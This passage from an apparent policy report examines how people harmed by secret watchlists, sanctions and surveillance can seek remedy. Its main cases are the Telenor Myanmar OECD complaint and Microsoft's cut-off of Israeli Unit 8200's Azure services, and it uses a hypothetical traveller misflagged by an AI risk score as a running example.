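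The Ombudsperson does not rule on whether the original listing was right, so a successful petitioner regains a bank account and the ability to travel but receives no finding of error or compensation. The office also depends on the UN for staff and money. Its head is classed as a consultant, as UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2023) complained, and the UN's cash shortage has put the interviews in doubt. The current mandate runs for 36 months from June 2024, according to United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime* (2024).

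People on the UN's other sanctions lists have a weaker route. They apply to an office called the Focal Point, which gained a larger role in 2024 but cannot recommend removing anyone, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024).

### The court that gives everyone the same answer

Europeans who suspect that American intelligence agencies have misused their data can complain to a body that has access to far more information than the Ombudsperson but tells complainants far less. The EU's Court of Justice had twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, partly because Europeans had no effective way to challenge American surveillance. In October 2022 President Joe Biden signed an executive order creating a two-level complaint procedure.

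The complainant writes to the data protection authority in their own country, which forwards the complaint to the civil liberties officer in the office that oversees American intelligence. The complainant does not have to show that any agency collected their data. The officer investigates and can order a correction. The complainant can then ask for a review by three judges of the Data Protection Review Court. The court is part of the Justice Department, and the attorney general appoints its judges from outside the government.

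The judges also appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who reads the file and argues for the complainant's interests. The advocate is not the complainant's lawyer and cannot tell them what is in the file, but can send them written questions after officials have checked the questions for secrets. The court's decisions bind the agencies, and it can order them to delete data, stop collecting it or recall reports that contain it.

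Every complainant gets the same reply, whether no agency ever watched them or the court has just ordered their illegally intercepted messages deleted. They are told that the review either found no violation or led to an order to put one right. The Commerce Department must check periodically whether the information has been declassified, but until it is, the complainant doesn't learn which of the two happened. No case had reached the court when the European Commission first reviewed the system in 2024. In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the arrangement by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who appealed.

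A tribunal can keep evidence secret and still give a complainant a meaningful answer. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance and holds closed sessions, tells complainants when it has ruled in their favour and can award them money. In 2022 it awarded about £229,000 to Kate Wilson, an environmental activist whom an undercover police officer had deceived into a relationship. When a complainant loses, however, the tribunal may not say whether the surveillance was lawful or never happened.

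### If a model raised the suspicion

None of these procedures was designed for a case like Nadia's, which began with a risk score of 91 and a fluent summary that described someone else's family. Her chance of finding the mistake would depend on which procedure applied.

| | TRIP | UN Ombudsperson | Data Protection Review Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer see the score? | If the agency put it in the file | If a state sends it | Probably, if it used intercepted data |
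| Does the reviewer see the data behind it? | Whatever the nominating agency holds | Whatever states choose to share | Yes, as far as the agencies kept it |
| Does the reviewer learn who supplied the model? | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| What does the applicant learn? | Usually little; some get reasons for a No Fly listing | Most of the reasoning | Nothing |
| What can change? | Watchlist status, or a number to separate namesakes | The sanctions end | Deletion or correction, in secret |

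Under TRIP, the outcome of Nadia's complaint depends largely on where the score is stored. If an analyst used it to nominate her to the watchlist, the screening centre would ask the agency for its reasons and might notice that the two women's birth dates did not match. But the nomination might mention only a family link to an armed group, with no sign that a program had suggested it. If the score stayed in the border agency's own system, her complaint would probably be among the 98.5% that have nothing to do with the watchlist.

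The Ombudsperson would be the most likely to expose the mistake, because an interview lets a person say that the file describes someone else. But the office deals with only one sanctions list, and a state can report a conclusion without explaining that software produced it. The Data Protection Review Court has the best access to raw records. It mainly reviews whether agencies collected and handled the data lawfully, but the executive order also sets accuracy standards for intelligence products, so a special advocate could argue that the summary violated them. To make that argument, the advocate would need an expert who could test the model and a traceability record of the kind that was missing after the strike at al-Qaim.

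None of the three can order a supplier to repair its product or pay for the harm. Someone who receives a neutral letter has no evidence for a lawsuit against the supplier. The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for national security.

European human rights law offers a partial answer, which comes from cases about detention. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights heard a case brought by foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had held on secret evidence, with special advocates acting for them. It ruled that an advocate is not enough if the person knows only vague allegations. The state has to disclose enough of the case for the person to give the advocate useful instructions. Lawyers call this summary the gist.

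For Nadia, the gist could be simply that her brother belongs to an armed group. If she has no brother, she can answer it at once, without seeing the score or knowing which company made the program. A gist would help much less if the model had flagged her because her flights and phone calls resembled those of known couriers. She could confirm the flights and calls, but she couldn't show that the resemblance meant nothing unless her advocate knew how many innocent travellers the model also flags.

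## Telenor Myanmar and the record of OECD complaints

None of the procedures for challenging a secret file applies to the company whose data or software led to the suspicion. A National Contact Point, the government office that hears complaints under the OECD Guidelines, can at least examine what the company did. The Guidelines are recommendations to multinational companies on responsible conduct. Governments adopted them in 1976 and added the complaint procedure in 2000. Contact points now exist in 52 countries, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026).

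A complaint against the Norwegian telephone company Telenor shows in detail what the OECD complaint procedure can do for people whom a state has persecuted with a company's help. It concerns customer records in Myanmar, not an AI system. The military government asked Telenor for names, call logs and locations, and its officers decided whom to arrest. The case still matters for AI because a program like the one that scored Nadia needs call logs and locations, and a company that supplies them is part of the supply chain. The people harmed also have to show much the same things as someone making a claim against an AI supplier.

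### The five steps of a complaint

Any interested person or organisation, from any country, can complain about a multinational company that operates in or from a country with a contact point. Complaining is free, and the complainant need not be the person harmed. The procedure covers only companies, so Nadia could complain about the integrator, the developer or the cloud host, but not about the border agency that made the decision.

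1. **Coordination.** If a complaint involves several countries, their contact points agree on which will lead. Usually it is the one where the company has its headquarters.
2. **Initial assessment.** The contact point decides whether the issues deserve further examination. Accepting a complaint does not mean that the company did anything wrong.
3. **Good offices.** The contact point offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, most often through mediation. Either side can refuse.
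4. **Conclusion.** The contact point publishes a final statement, which may recommend changes. Some contact points also issue a determination, a finding on whether the company observed the Guidelines.
5. **Follow-up.** The contact point checks later whether the parties have carried out the agreement or the recommendations.

The whole procedure should take 12 to 14 months. The contact point cannot order a company to attend a meeting, hand over a document or pay anyone.

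### Telenor and the military government

Telenor, which is majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. The new government soon began asking for the records of people it suspected of opposing it. Telenor had a procedure for referring dangerous requests to senior managers, and had refused 14% of requests in 2019 and 6% in 2020. After the coup it refused none. This change is not visible in Telenor's published figures, which give a compliance rate of 96% for 153 requests across the whole of 2021. If both statements are correct, the roughly six refusals that year must all have come in January.

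Open Society Justice Initiative's *Justice and Accountability Initiative v. Telenor ASA* describes what followed two of these requests. On 31 October 2021 the military asked for the call log of Phyo Zeya Thaw, a rapper and former member of parliament. An internal assessment warned that handing it over would probably lead to his arrest, but Telenor's subsidiary told the parent company about the request and complied. The military arrested him 18 days after the request, and he was sentenced to death in a closed trial. In July 2022 his widow, Thazin Nyunt Aung, read in a newspaper that he had been hanged. The second request concerned Aung Thu, an activist who was about to leave prison after prosecutors dropped a sedition charge. The military had requested his records by then, and officers rearrested him at the prison gate. He received a five-year sentence under terrorism laws.

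Telenor had also installed equipment that could intercept calls as they happened. It refused to switch the equipment on, and says mounting pressure to do so forced it to leave the country. It considered returning its licence or shutting the network down at once, but decided a sale would do the least harm. In July 2021 it announced that it would sell the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. The buyer would receive the stored customer records and the interception equipment.

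On 27 July 2021 SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, complained to the Norwegian contact point on behalf of 474 organisations in Myanmar. Their names were disclosed only to the contact point, because publishing them would have endangered their members. The organisations argued that Telenor had not properly examined what the sale of Telenor Myanmar would mean for its customers, had not consulted the people at risk, and had not been open about its assessment.

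The contact point accepted the complaint two months later, but Telenor asked to postpone mediation until its staff were safe. In December the organisations asked the company to assure them that it would not transfer customer data while the complaint was open, and the parties left the question to the mediators. By then the government was insisting on a local majority owner, and M1 had to bring in the Shwe Byain Phyu Group, which had close ties to the military. A contact point cannot halt a transaction while a case is pending, as a court sometimes can, so the transfer that the complainants most wanted to prevent was complete when the sale went through on 25 March 2022. Mediation began on 13 June.

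At least one customer, an activist whom SOMO's *The Telenor Myanmar scandal* calls Ko Ye, wrote to Telenor asking it to delete his data, and the company refused. Telenor told the contact point that its data centre was in an area under martial law and that employees who deleted records could have faced execution without trial.

### The memorandum and the failed talks on a fund

After three days of talks in Stockholm, the two sides signed a memorandum. They agreed that every way for Telenor to leave Myanmar had carried severe risks for customers and for its 734 local employees, and that the government's demand for a local owner had increased those risks. Telenor promised to pay for an independent study of how people's digital records exposed them to the military. The two sides would then explore an independent "digital security relief mechanism" to give people at risk financial, legal and technical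 support. They hoped to reach a full agreement by the end of October 2022.

The researchers did not begin the study until June 2023, and they delivered it in April 2024. They described the relief mechanism as a fund of some kind and listed eleven questions to answer before setting it up, including how to help people without putting them in further danger. The complainants then made a detailed proposal. A group of local and international organisations would run the fund, which would pay for safer ways to communicate, access to virtual private networks (VPNs) and emergency grants. Telenor would contribute $180 million, or $10 for each of its 18 million former customers, roughly what a customer first paid for a SIM card and credit.

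Telenor objected that this went beyond the memorandum and the study, and said the mechanism's only purpose should be to teach people about digital risks. The mediators had planned a final session for spring 2024, but it was cancelled shortly beforehand, and the two sides disagree about why. The memorandum had left the fund's purpose and size open, and a company that has promised only to "explore" a fund can keep its promise without paying anything into one.

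### The finding of December 2025

Because the parties had not reached an agreement, the Norwegian National Contact Point had to decide whether Telenor had properly examined the risks of leaving Myanmar and what part it should play in repairing the harm. Its *Final Statement* (2025), published on 11 December, found that the company's human rights due diligence had not matched the severity and likelihood of the harm.

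The central disagreement was over whether Telenor could put its employees' safety ahead of its customers'. Shortly after the coup, the company drew up a list of priorities that put staff safety first, followed by keeping the network running, being open about military orders where possible, and protecting the business. Customer safety was not on the list, although Telenor has said it was also one of its principles. The company argued that staff who disobeyed the military risked prison, torture or death. The contact point accepted that the danger was real but thought it improbable that the risk to employees outweighed the risk to customers in every case. It held that a company may not systematically put one group first and must weigh the dangers as they change.

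This reasoning would be hard to apply to a manager in Yangon who had received a military order, but it is more convincing for steps that did not require defying one. Telenor could have warned customers about surveillance and helped those most at risk to protect themselves. It could have kept less data, and written human rights obligations into the contract with M1 instead of relying on spoken assurances. Some of these steps would have worked best before 2021, but when the coup came, Telenor had no plan for leaving the country. The contact point called this omission "striking in hindsight", since the military had never given up control and had driven out much of the Rohingya minority in 2017. The same contact point had already criticised Telenor, after an earlier complaint, for overlooking the risks to the Rohingya.

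The contact point could not check much of the company's account. Telenor withheld its risk assessments, citing danger to its employees and sources in Myanmar, and the contact point would not accept any document that it could not also show the complainants. It therefore relied on the memorandum, public reports and what the parties had written. The most damaging details, about how the company had answered the military's requests, came from articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK in August 2025, four years after the complaint.

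The contact point thought that giving data to a military that used it to track opponents may count as contributing to the harm, and that Telenor could have foreseen the misuse. But the military had many sources of information, and Telenor's records were probably only "part of a puzzle". The contact point did not investigate whether the records had led to any particular arrest. It also did not decide whether Telenor had contributed to the harm overall or was only linked to it, which normally determines whether a company should provide remedy. It told Telenor to take an active role in remedy by continuing the commitments in the memorandum, including financial support for the fund. Telenor had already made most of these promises three years earlier.

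Telenor disagreed with several of the conclusions. In its reply, Telenor (2025) said it had made its decisions under heavy pressure from the military government and international sanctions, based on the information available at the time.

### What the customers received, and what they are suing for

The complaint led to a study of digital risks, a closed discussion with the company's experts, a law firm's review of lessons and a public finding, but no customer received money, medical care or help moving somewhere safer as a result. OECD Watch, an international network of organisations that monitors these complaints, lists the outcome as "No resolution". The finding came 1,598 days after the complaint. The contact point plans to check on progress in December 2026, a year after the finding.

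Two months before the finding, customers and organisations from Myanmar gave notice that they would sue. On 8 April 2026 the Justice and Accountability Initiative, a Swedish non-profit, filed a class action in Norway for the customers whose data Telenor had shared, covering at least 1,253 phone numbers. It seeks €9,000 for each, or about €11.3 million in total. The lawsuit would pay a small group more per person than the fund, which would have spread a much larger sum across everyone at risk.

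The class action treats the disclosure itself as the wrong, so its members do not have to prove that their records led to an arrest. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Telenor lawsuit* describes two separate claims that do allege such a link, one over the execution of Zeya Thaw and the other over a customer's imprisonment. These claims are worth more to the people concerned if they succeed, but they require proof of the link, a question the contact point left open.

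On 17 September 2026 NRK reported that a district court near Oslo had allowed the class action to proceed. The action covers every affected customer who does not opt out (B.T., *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til militærstyre*, 2026). This helps people in hiding, who might not dare to put their names to a claim. Telenor has appealed (Hasselgård and Nordahl, *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*, 2026). It argues that the conditions for a class action are not met and that it owes no compensation.

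Norwegian police searched Telenor's headquarters in the same week as the ruling. They suspect the company of aiding crimes against humanity and of transferring sanctioned surveillance equipment without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). Telenor says that it had no real choice, that it is cooperating, and that no individual is under investigation. In October a customer also complained about Norway to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks whether the country applies European market rules. Digi.no's *Telenor-kunde fra Myanmar klager Norge inn for Esa* (2026) reports that he accuses the Norwegian authorities of failing to protect his personal data when Telenor sold its Myanmar business.

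### The chance of success at each stage

Contact points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record of 58. Individuals brought 71% of them. The contact points also closed 56 complaints in 2025, many from earlier years, and these are the best evidence of a complainant's chances. The numbers in the table are calculated from the OECD's counts and percentages.

| Stage or result | Complaints | Share of the 56 closed |
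|---|---|---|
| Contact point accepted the complaint | 30 | 54% |
| The parties went to mediation | 12 | 21% |
| Mediation led to an agreement | 3 | 5% |
| The parties reached an agreement by any route | 7 | 13% |
| Contact point found that the company had not observed the Guidelines | 7 | 13% |

The OECD's report gives the total number of agreements as seven but also says that only 25% of mediations succeeded, and its main text does not explain the difference. Mediation took place in 40% of the 30 accepted complaints, which makes 12, and a quarter of 12 is three. The report's figures for determinations confirm the total of seven. Contact points issued seven determinations, which was 30% of the accepted complaints that ended without agreement. There were therefore about 23 such complaints:

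7 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 23 without agreement

30 − 23 = 7 with agreement

The other four agreements probably came from talks without formal mediation, either with the contact point's help or directly between the parties. One complainant in four (14 in all) got either an agreement or a determination, with seven of each.

Contact points accepted 12 of the 14 complaints from non-governmental organisations (86%), five of the eight from trade unions (63%) and 11 of the 28 from individuals (39%). The OECD suggests that individuals may have trouble building a case and may not understand what a contact point can examine. If about 23% of accepted complaints led to an agreement, whether they came from non-governmental organisations or individuals, roughly one in five of all complaints from these organisations would reach one, compared with one in eleven from individuals. This is a rough estimate, but it gives Nadia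 a good reason to find an organisation before she complains.

Her complaint could also take years. Complaints that contact points concluded in 2025 had taken an average of 883 days, or about 29 months. That was six months faster than in 2024 but still more than twice the recommended time. The success rate of mediation fell from 73% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, and then to 25%. One possible reason is that contact points are now persuading more reluctant companies to take part, and those companies are less willing to settle.

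### Agreements that repaired something

An agreement is a poor measure of remedy, because it may contain only a promise to revise a policy. Telenor's memorandum would have looked like a success in 2022. OECD Watch tracks complaints by communities and non-governmental organisations, but not those by unions or individuals. Its *State of Remedy 2024* counted three agreements reached that year with help from contact points and one that the parties reached outside the procedure. OECD Watch thinks that a small minority of contact points produce most of the useful results, and that the majority give neither side much reason to take part.

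In an earlier review of the procedure's first 15 years, the network found that 35 of 250 complaints (14%) had brought some benefit and three (about 1%) had directly improved conditions for the people harmed. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2025* (2026) is more positive, and concludes that many complaints have contributed to remedy or changed how companies behave. It still argues that voluntary standards are not enough and governments need to pass binding laws. The network campaigns for such laws, but its count for 2024 gives little reason to think that the OECD's figures understate what complainants receive.

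### Spyware, a cable and drivers' accounts

Contact points have handled several complaints about companies that supplied security forces. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point about Gamma International, a company connected with FinFisher, spyware that can copy files from an infected computer and switch on its microphone. Researchers had found the program in emails sent to Bahraini activists. Gamma would not discuss its customers. In 2015 the contact point found that the company lacked the human rights policy and due diligence that the Guidelines call for. But it could not confirm that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, so its finding covered only the company's general conduct and the activists received no remedy.

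Another British complaint failed at the first stage. The telecommunications company BT had a contract with the US military for a cable between a US base in England and one in Djibouti, from which drones flew over Yemen and Somalia. Reprieve, a legal charity, complained in 2013 and again in 2014 that BT was helping with unlawful strikes. The contact point declined to examine the case because Reprieve had not shown a specific enough link between the cable and the strikes. A cloud host could make the same argument if its computers ran a targeting system along with thousands of other programs.

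A complaint can do better when everyone knows what the company supplied. G4S, a security company, maintained scanners at Israeli military checkpoints and equipment in prisons. Lawyers for Palestinian Human Rights filed a complaint, and in 2015 the British contact point found that G4S had not done enough about abuses linked to it through its business relationship. The contact point rejected the wider claim that G4S had failed to respect human rights in general. In 2016 G4S announced that it would sell its Israeli business, calling this a commercial decision. The complaint may have influenced that decision, but the complainants won no compensation.

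The clearest ruling on automated decisions came from the Netherlands and concerned a private company's own decisions. In April 2021 an international alliance of drivers complained that Uber had harmed them through low pay, poor protection during the pandemic and blocking their accounts. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. In May 2025 the Dutch contact point found that how Uber deactivated drivers did not meet the Guidelines' standards on transparency, discrimination and ways to complain, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions and allegations of racial bias. It also found fault with how Uber checked drivers' earnings and consulted them.

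The Dutch contact point asked whether people could understand a decision and contest it. It did not have to inspect Uber's software or decide whether the company had wrongly blocked a particular driver. A similar complaint about the program that scored Nadia might succeed if the integrator had sold it with no way to report a mix-up between two people with the same name. The complaint would not restore her job or remove the score from the agency's database.

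No contact point seems to have issued a determination on an AI system used by an army, police force or border agency. In 2025, complaints about information and communication companies, a group that includes AI developers, reached 13, nearly double their usual share. Public administration and defence was one of two sectors, out of 19, with no complaints. That category mainly covers government bodies, so a complaint about an arms manufacturer would probably be counted under another sector.

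### Why complaints rarely end in payment

Filing a complaint is free, but pursuing one takes a lot of work. SOMO had to collect evidence, negotiate over a study, attend mediation abroad and answer questions for more than four years. Most people harmed by a state cannot do this alone, and the contact points have few staff to help them. On average each has 1.79 full-time staff, and 20 of the 52 have one or fewer. Norway's contact point is better staffed than most, but it still took almost twice the average time to handle the Telenor complaint.

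Refusal by the company was the most common reason accepted complaints failed to reach an agreement in 2025, accounting for 39% of those failures, or about nine of 23. Some governments try to discourage refusal. Contact points in about nine countries tell the officials who decide on export credits or trade support how a company has behaved. In 2015 Canada withdrew its trade support from China Gold International Resources, a mining company that had refused to engage with a complaint about a mine in Tibet. The threat of losing such support may matter little to a military contractor whose main customer is its own government.

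Secrecy is a greater obstacle in security cases. The Norwegian rule that both sides must see the same evidence is fair to complainants, but it also lets a company keep a sensitive document out of the case. An Ombudsperson or a security-cleared judge can read a file that the complainant may not see, whereas a contact point has no special advocates and cannot demand a file. If the integrator said that its contract with the border agency was classified, the contact point would have to rely on what was already public.

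Lawsuits can also slow a complaint down. A company may say less in mediation if it fears that its statements will later come up in court, and it may ask the contact point to wait for the court's ruling. Telenor asked for such a delay in October 2025. The Norwegian contact point refused because its finding concerned the Guidelines, not legal liability, and it did not expect the finding to prejudice either side. It also thought that its recommendations could help people in future, while the court would deal with past losses. If it had agreed to wait, the complainants might not have had a finding for several more years.

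Even a complainant who overcomes all these obstacles may not get a finding, let alone payment. Only seven contact points issued a determination in the three years to 2025, although some of the others closed few complaints or none. All seven determinations in 2025 went against the company. If a country's contact point does not issue determinations, a company can refuse mediation and expect nothing worse than a list of recommendations.

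### The case for recommendations and follow-up

Defenders of the system argue that agreements and payments are too narrow a test. In 2025, 96% of final statements in cases without agreement contained recommendations, up from 75% the year before, and the share of such cases with determinations rose from 12% to 30%. Recommendations and determinations can lead a company to change a policy that affects far more people than the complainants, and the contact point can publish its view even if the company refuses mediation.

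People can also use the procedure in places where they cannot safely or realistically sue. A quarter of the complaints closed in 2025 came from a country outside the system and concerned a company based inside it, as the Telenor complaint did. The 474 organisations behind that complaint remained anonymous and did not have to prove that the company's data had caused any particular arrest. They obtained an official finding against the company on evidence that might not have been enough to win damages in court.

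Follow-up can also produce results years later. In 2019 three organisations complained in Britain about Bonsucro, a sugar certification body that had readmitted a Thai company accused of abuses in Cambodia. Mediation failed, and in 2022 the contact point found that Bonsucro had not met the Guidelines' standards on due diligence. When officials contacted the parties again in September 2024, the parties resumed talks and later reported an agreement on the underlying dispute. They might not have reached it if the procedure had ended with the 2022 finding.

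That case seems to be unusual. Contact points promised a follow-up in two-thirds of their final statements in 2025, but they often fail to carry out the checks they plan. They had planned checks in 16 cases in 2024 and reported on only six in 2025. Companies had carried out all the recommendations in two of the six cases and none in another two. In the remaining two, the contact points recorded what each side said without reaching a conclusion.

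Findings can also strengthen a lawsuit. The Telenor customers gave notice of their lawsuit shortly after NRK's reports and two months before the finding. This timing suggests that the complaint process played a modest role in prompting the lawsuit, although Eye on ESG, a legal commentary, argues that the Telenor statement shows how the process can prompt civil claims. The finding may still help the customers show what Telenor could have foreseen. But the Norwegian contact point stressed that a court may reach a different conclusion, because whether a company is legally liable and whether it followed the Guidelines are separate questions.

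### What the AI guidance adds

In 2026 the OECD adopted its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance applies to AI the six steps the OECD already recommends to companies in general: adopt a policy, identify possible harm, prevent or reduce it, check the results, report on them, and provide or cooperate in remedy where appropriate. It covers companies along the AI supply chain, from those that provide data and computing to those that use a finished system.

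The AI guidance gives contact points a more specific standard for judging a supplier. The Norwegian contact point used the OECD's 2018 general due diligence guidance to assess how Telenor had left Myanmar and whether the company had contributed to the harm. In a complaint about the program that scored Nadia, the AI guidance could help her argue that the integrator should have foreseen mistaken identities, tested for them and kept watching for them after the sale. She would not first have to prove that the score had caused her detention.

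The guidance does not bind companies or give contact points new powers. A contact point with one or two staff would still struggle to test a model, and it could not make an agency reveal how it had used one. The guidance may therefore make it easier to show that a supplier was careless than how that carelessness harmed a particular person. It also leaves much of the remedy to the company, including any complaint channel it chooses to run.

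## Microsoft, Unit 8200 and the record of company grievance channels

A company can move faster than a National Contact Point. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using, 50 days after journalists reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Norwegian contact point took more than four years to reach a finding on Telenor. But Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service against a customer, and the Palestinians on the recordings have no contract with Microsoft. The company has not reported giving any of them a notice, a payment or an apology.

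### Two reviews of the same customer

Microsoft sells the Israeli defence ministry software, professional services, AI tools such as translation, and storage and computing on its Azure cloud platform. In early 2025, after press reports and complaints from its employees, it reviewed whether the army had used these products to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers, helped by an outside firm, interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that the review had found no evidence of harm and no breach of its terms of service.

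The announcement's finding of "no evidence" covered only work that Microsoft had some record of. The company said it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' cloud services. It added that armies typically run surveillance on their own programs or on those of defence contractors.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure to store millions of intercepted calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. The Guardian reported that Microsoft's Dutch servers held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or some 200 million hours of audio. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), sources in the unit told the reporters that it had used the calls, alongside AI targeting tools, to find bombing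 targets in Gaza. In the West Bank the authorities reportedly used them to blackmail and detain people, or to justify a killing afterwards. No court has tested these accounts.

Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy. The reviewers searched Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and did not open the ministry's files. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that these records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

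Both reviews relied on Microsoft's staff and documents, but only the second found anything. The first looked for harm to people, while the second looked for a particular kind of storage. The reporters had also told Microsoft which unit to look at, what kind of files it kept and in which country. Smith thanked The Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not reach. An ordinary complaint would have needed similar detail, but people in Gaza cannot know that their calls are stored in a Dutch data centre.

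### What the customer lost and what the people on the recordings got

The ministry lost only the subscriptions that Microsoft specified. It still buys software, professional services, Azure and AI services, and Microsoft still does cybersecurity work for Israel. The unit probably kept its recordings. According to press accounts collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August report. GeekWire reported that intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, and that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered The Guardian's questions. A senior Israeli defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the cut-off did not harm the army's operations. An official has reason to play down the effect, but the claim is consistent with the unit having already moved its files.

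| | The defence ministry | The people on the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Microsoft told it which services would end | None reported |
| Chance to respond | It could show that its use met the terms | None reported |
| The recordings | It moved them to another provider | They cannot find out who holds their calls |
| Services or repair | It lost some storage and AI tools and kept the rest | No money, care or apology |
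| Future protection | Microsoft will check new security contracts more closely | The same checks, which they cannot set in motion |

Microsoft used its influence over the customer, as a company directly linked to a harm should under the Guiding Principles. It has not said publicly whether it also contributed to the harm. If it did, the Principles would oblige it to help with remedy. It has treated the matter as a question of compliance with its terms of service, which the company and its customer can settle between themselves.

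Even a company that wanted to help would have faced a difficult choice over the recordings. Deleting them would have removed a danger to the people on them, but also destroyed the best proof that they had been recorded. Freezing them would have kept the proof, but Microsoft would have had to keep a government from its own data. Letting the customer take them away did not protect the people on the recordings or leave them with proof.

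### The complaint in Dublin

In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, took the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, against technology companies with European headquarters in Ireland. The GDPR covers processing by a company's European establishment wherever the people concerned live, so someone in Gaza can complain in Dublin without being Microsoft's customer. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025), the ICCL said it acted for Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank and for people in the EU who often speak to them.

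The 25-page complaint includes screenshots that whistleblowers took from Microsoft's internal systems. According to the council, the unit began moving its files to Israel on 7 August, the day after the press report. Microsoft had sharply raised the ministry's storage quotas, which limit how much data a customer can move at once, and did not open its review until 15 August. The council argues that Microsoft helped put the evidence beyond the reach of European regulators. Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this customer chose to move it, and that the transfer "in no way impeded" the investigation.

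Microsoft's answer holds for its own review, which used business records that were not moved, but not for a regulator trying to find out whose calls Unit 8200 stored, because only the files could show that.

RTÉ reported that the council asked the commission to stop the processing and to consider fines in the GDPR's upper tier, which reaches 4% of worldwide annual revenue. For Microsoft, the maximum would be about $11.3 billion, based on its latest annual revenue at the time, $281.7 billion. The commission said in December 2025 that it was assessing the complaint, and it has announced no decision in the year since.

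The complaint also covers a second system, Al Munasseq, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*. Palestinians use this app to apply for Israeli permits to work, travel or get medical treatment. Applicants submit fingerprints and photographs, and permit holders must send a selfie with their location to prove they have returned. In early December 2026 the Irish regulator was waiting for Microsoft to answer questions about a complaint over parts of the app hosted in Ireland, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. That is probably the council's complaint, and the questions are the only sign of progress so far.

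On 7 December 2026 the Rights Forum, a Dutch organisation, and the campaign group Ekō asked the Dutch data protection authority to act as well. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reports that Amnesty International's technical team traced the app's monitoring and login functions to Microsoft's Dutch servers. The Israeli office that runs the app calls it "entirely voluntary" and says every service is available by other means. A woman who uses it told Ekō's researchers she feared the authorities would permanently know where she lived. Microsoft promised to answer regulators' questions.

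Regulators may be able to do more about the app than about the calls. The recordings have apparently left Europe, but if the groups are right, the app still runs there, so an order to stop it could have some effect. A fine would go to the state, not to the people affected, and it might not come soon. In September 2026 the Irish commission fined Google more than €400 million over complaints dating back as far as 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026). Irish courts have to confirm a fine before the company owes it. The commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026).

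### What Microsoft published

When Microsoft opened the second review, it promised to publish the factual findings. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, covers them in a few paragraphs. The findings are the same as in September 2025: evidence of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of the use of AI services. The company doesn't say how many people the unit recorded, how long the storage lasted, which AI services the unit used or what it used them for.

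Critics had expected more. In May 2026 the EFF, Amnesty International and three other groups had asked Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. The Decoder pointed out that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data, and that Microsoft had not mentioned the departure of staff at its Israeli subsidiary. In December a coalition of legal groups told the company, in Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), that it still owed the public a full report. The coalition wants an independent investigation of all Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli government, and argues that there is a reasonable basis to conclude that the contracts contribute to war crimes and genocide.

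Microsoft's promised changes are mostly meant to catch the next case earlier. The company is tightening its review of national security deals before it signs them, and it will re-examine existing contracts when circumstances change, such as when a war starts. The National (2026) reported that it is also reviewing how it manages employees who hold security clearances in certain countries. That could matter a great deal, because engineers with clearances may be forbidden to tell head office what a customer is doing.

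The company has also added a section called Trusted Technology Review to its internal reporting portal, where employees can anonymously report misuse of its technology. This is a sensible reform, because employees supplied the screenshots in the Irish complaint, but a Palestinian who suspects that the army has recordings of her calls cannot use the portal.

### How many companies have a channel that outsiders can use

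Many large companies have some way for people to complain. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that scores companies on social issues, checks three things separately in its Corporate Human Rights Benchmark: whether workers have a channel, whether outside individuals and communities have one, and whether the company publishes how many complaints it received and what came of them. Staff hotlines are common, channels open to outsiders are less so, and few companies publish results. The alliance's 2024 Social Benchmark assessed 2,000 companies on the first two kinds of channel.

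A benchmark of this sort is based on what companies disclose, so a good score shows that a channel exists on paper, not whether anyone received a remedy. Published complaint figures can mislead too. If one company reports five complaints and resolves all of them, while another reports 500 and resolves half, the first has a perfect rate but the second has resolved 50 times as many cases. The first company may have harmed fewer people, or its complaint form may be hard to find.

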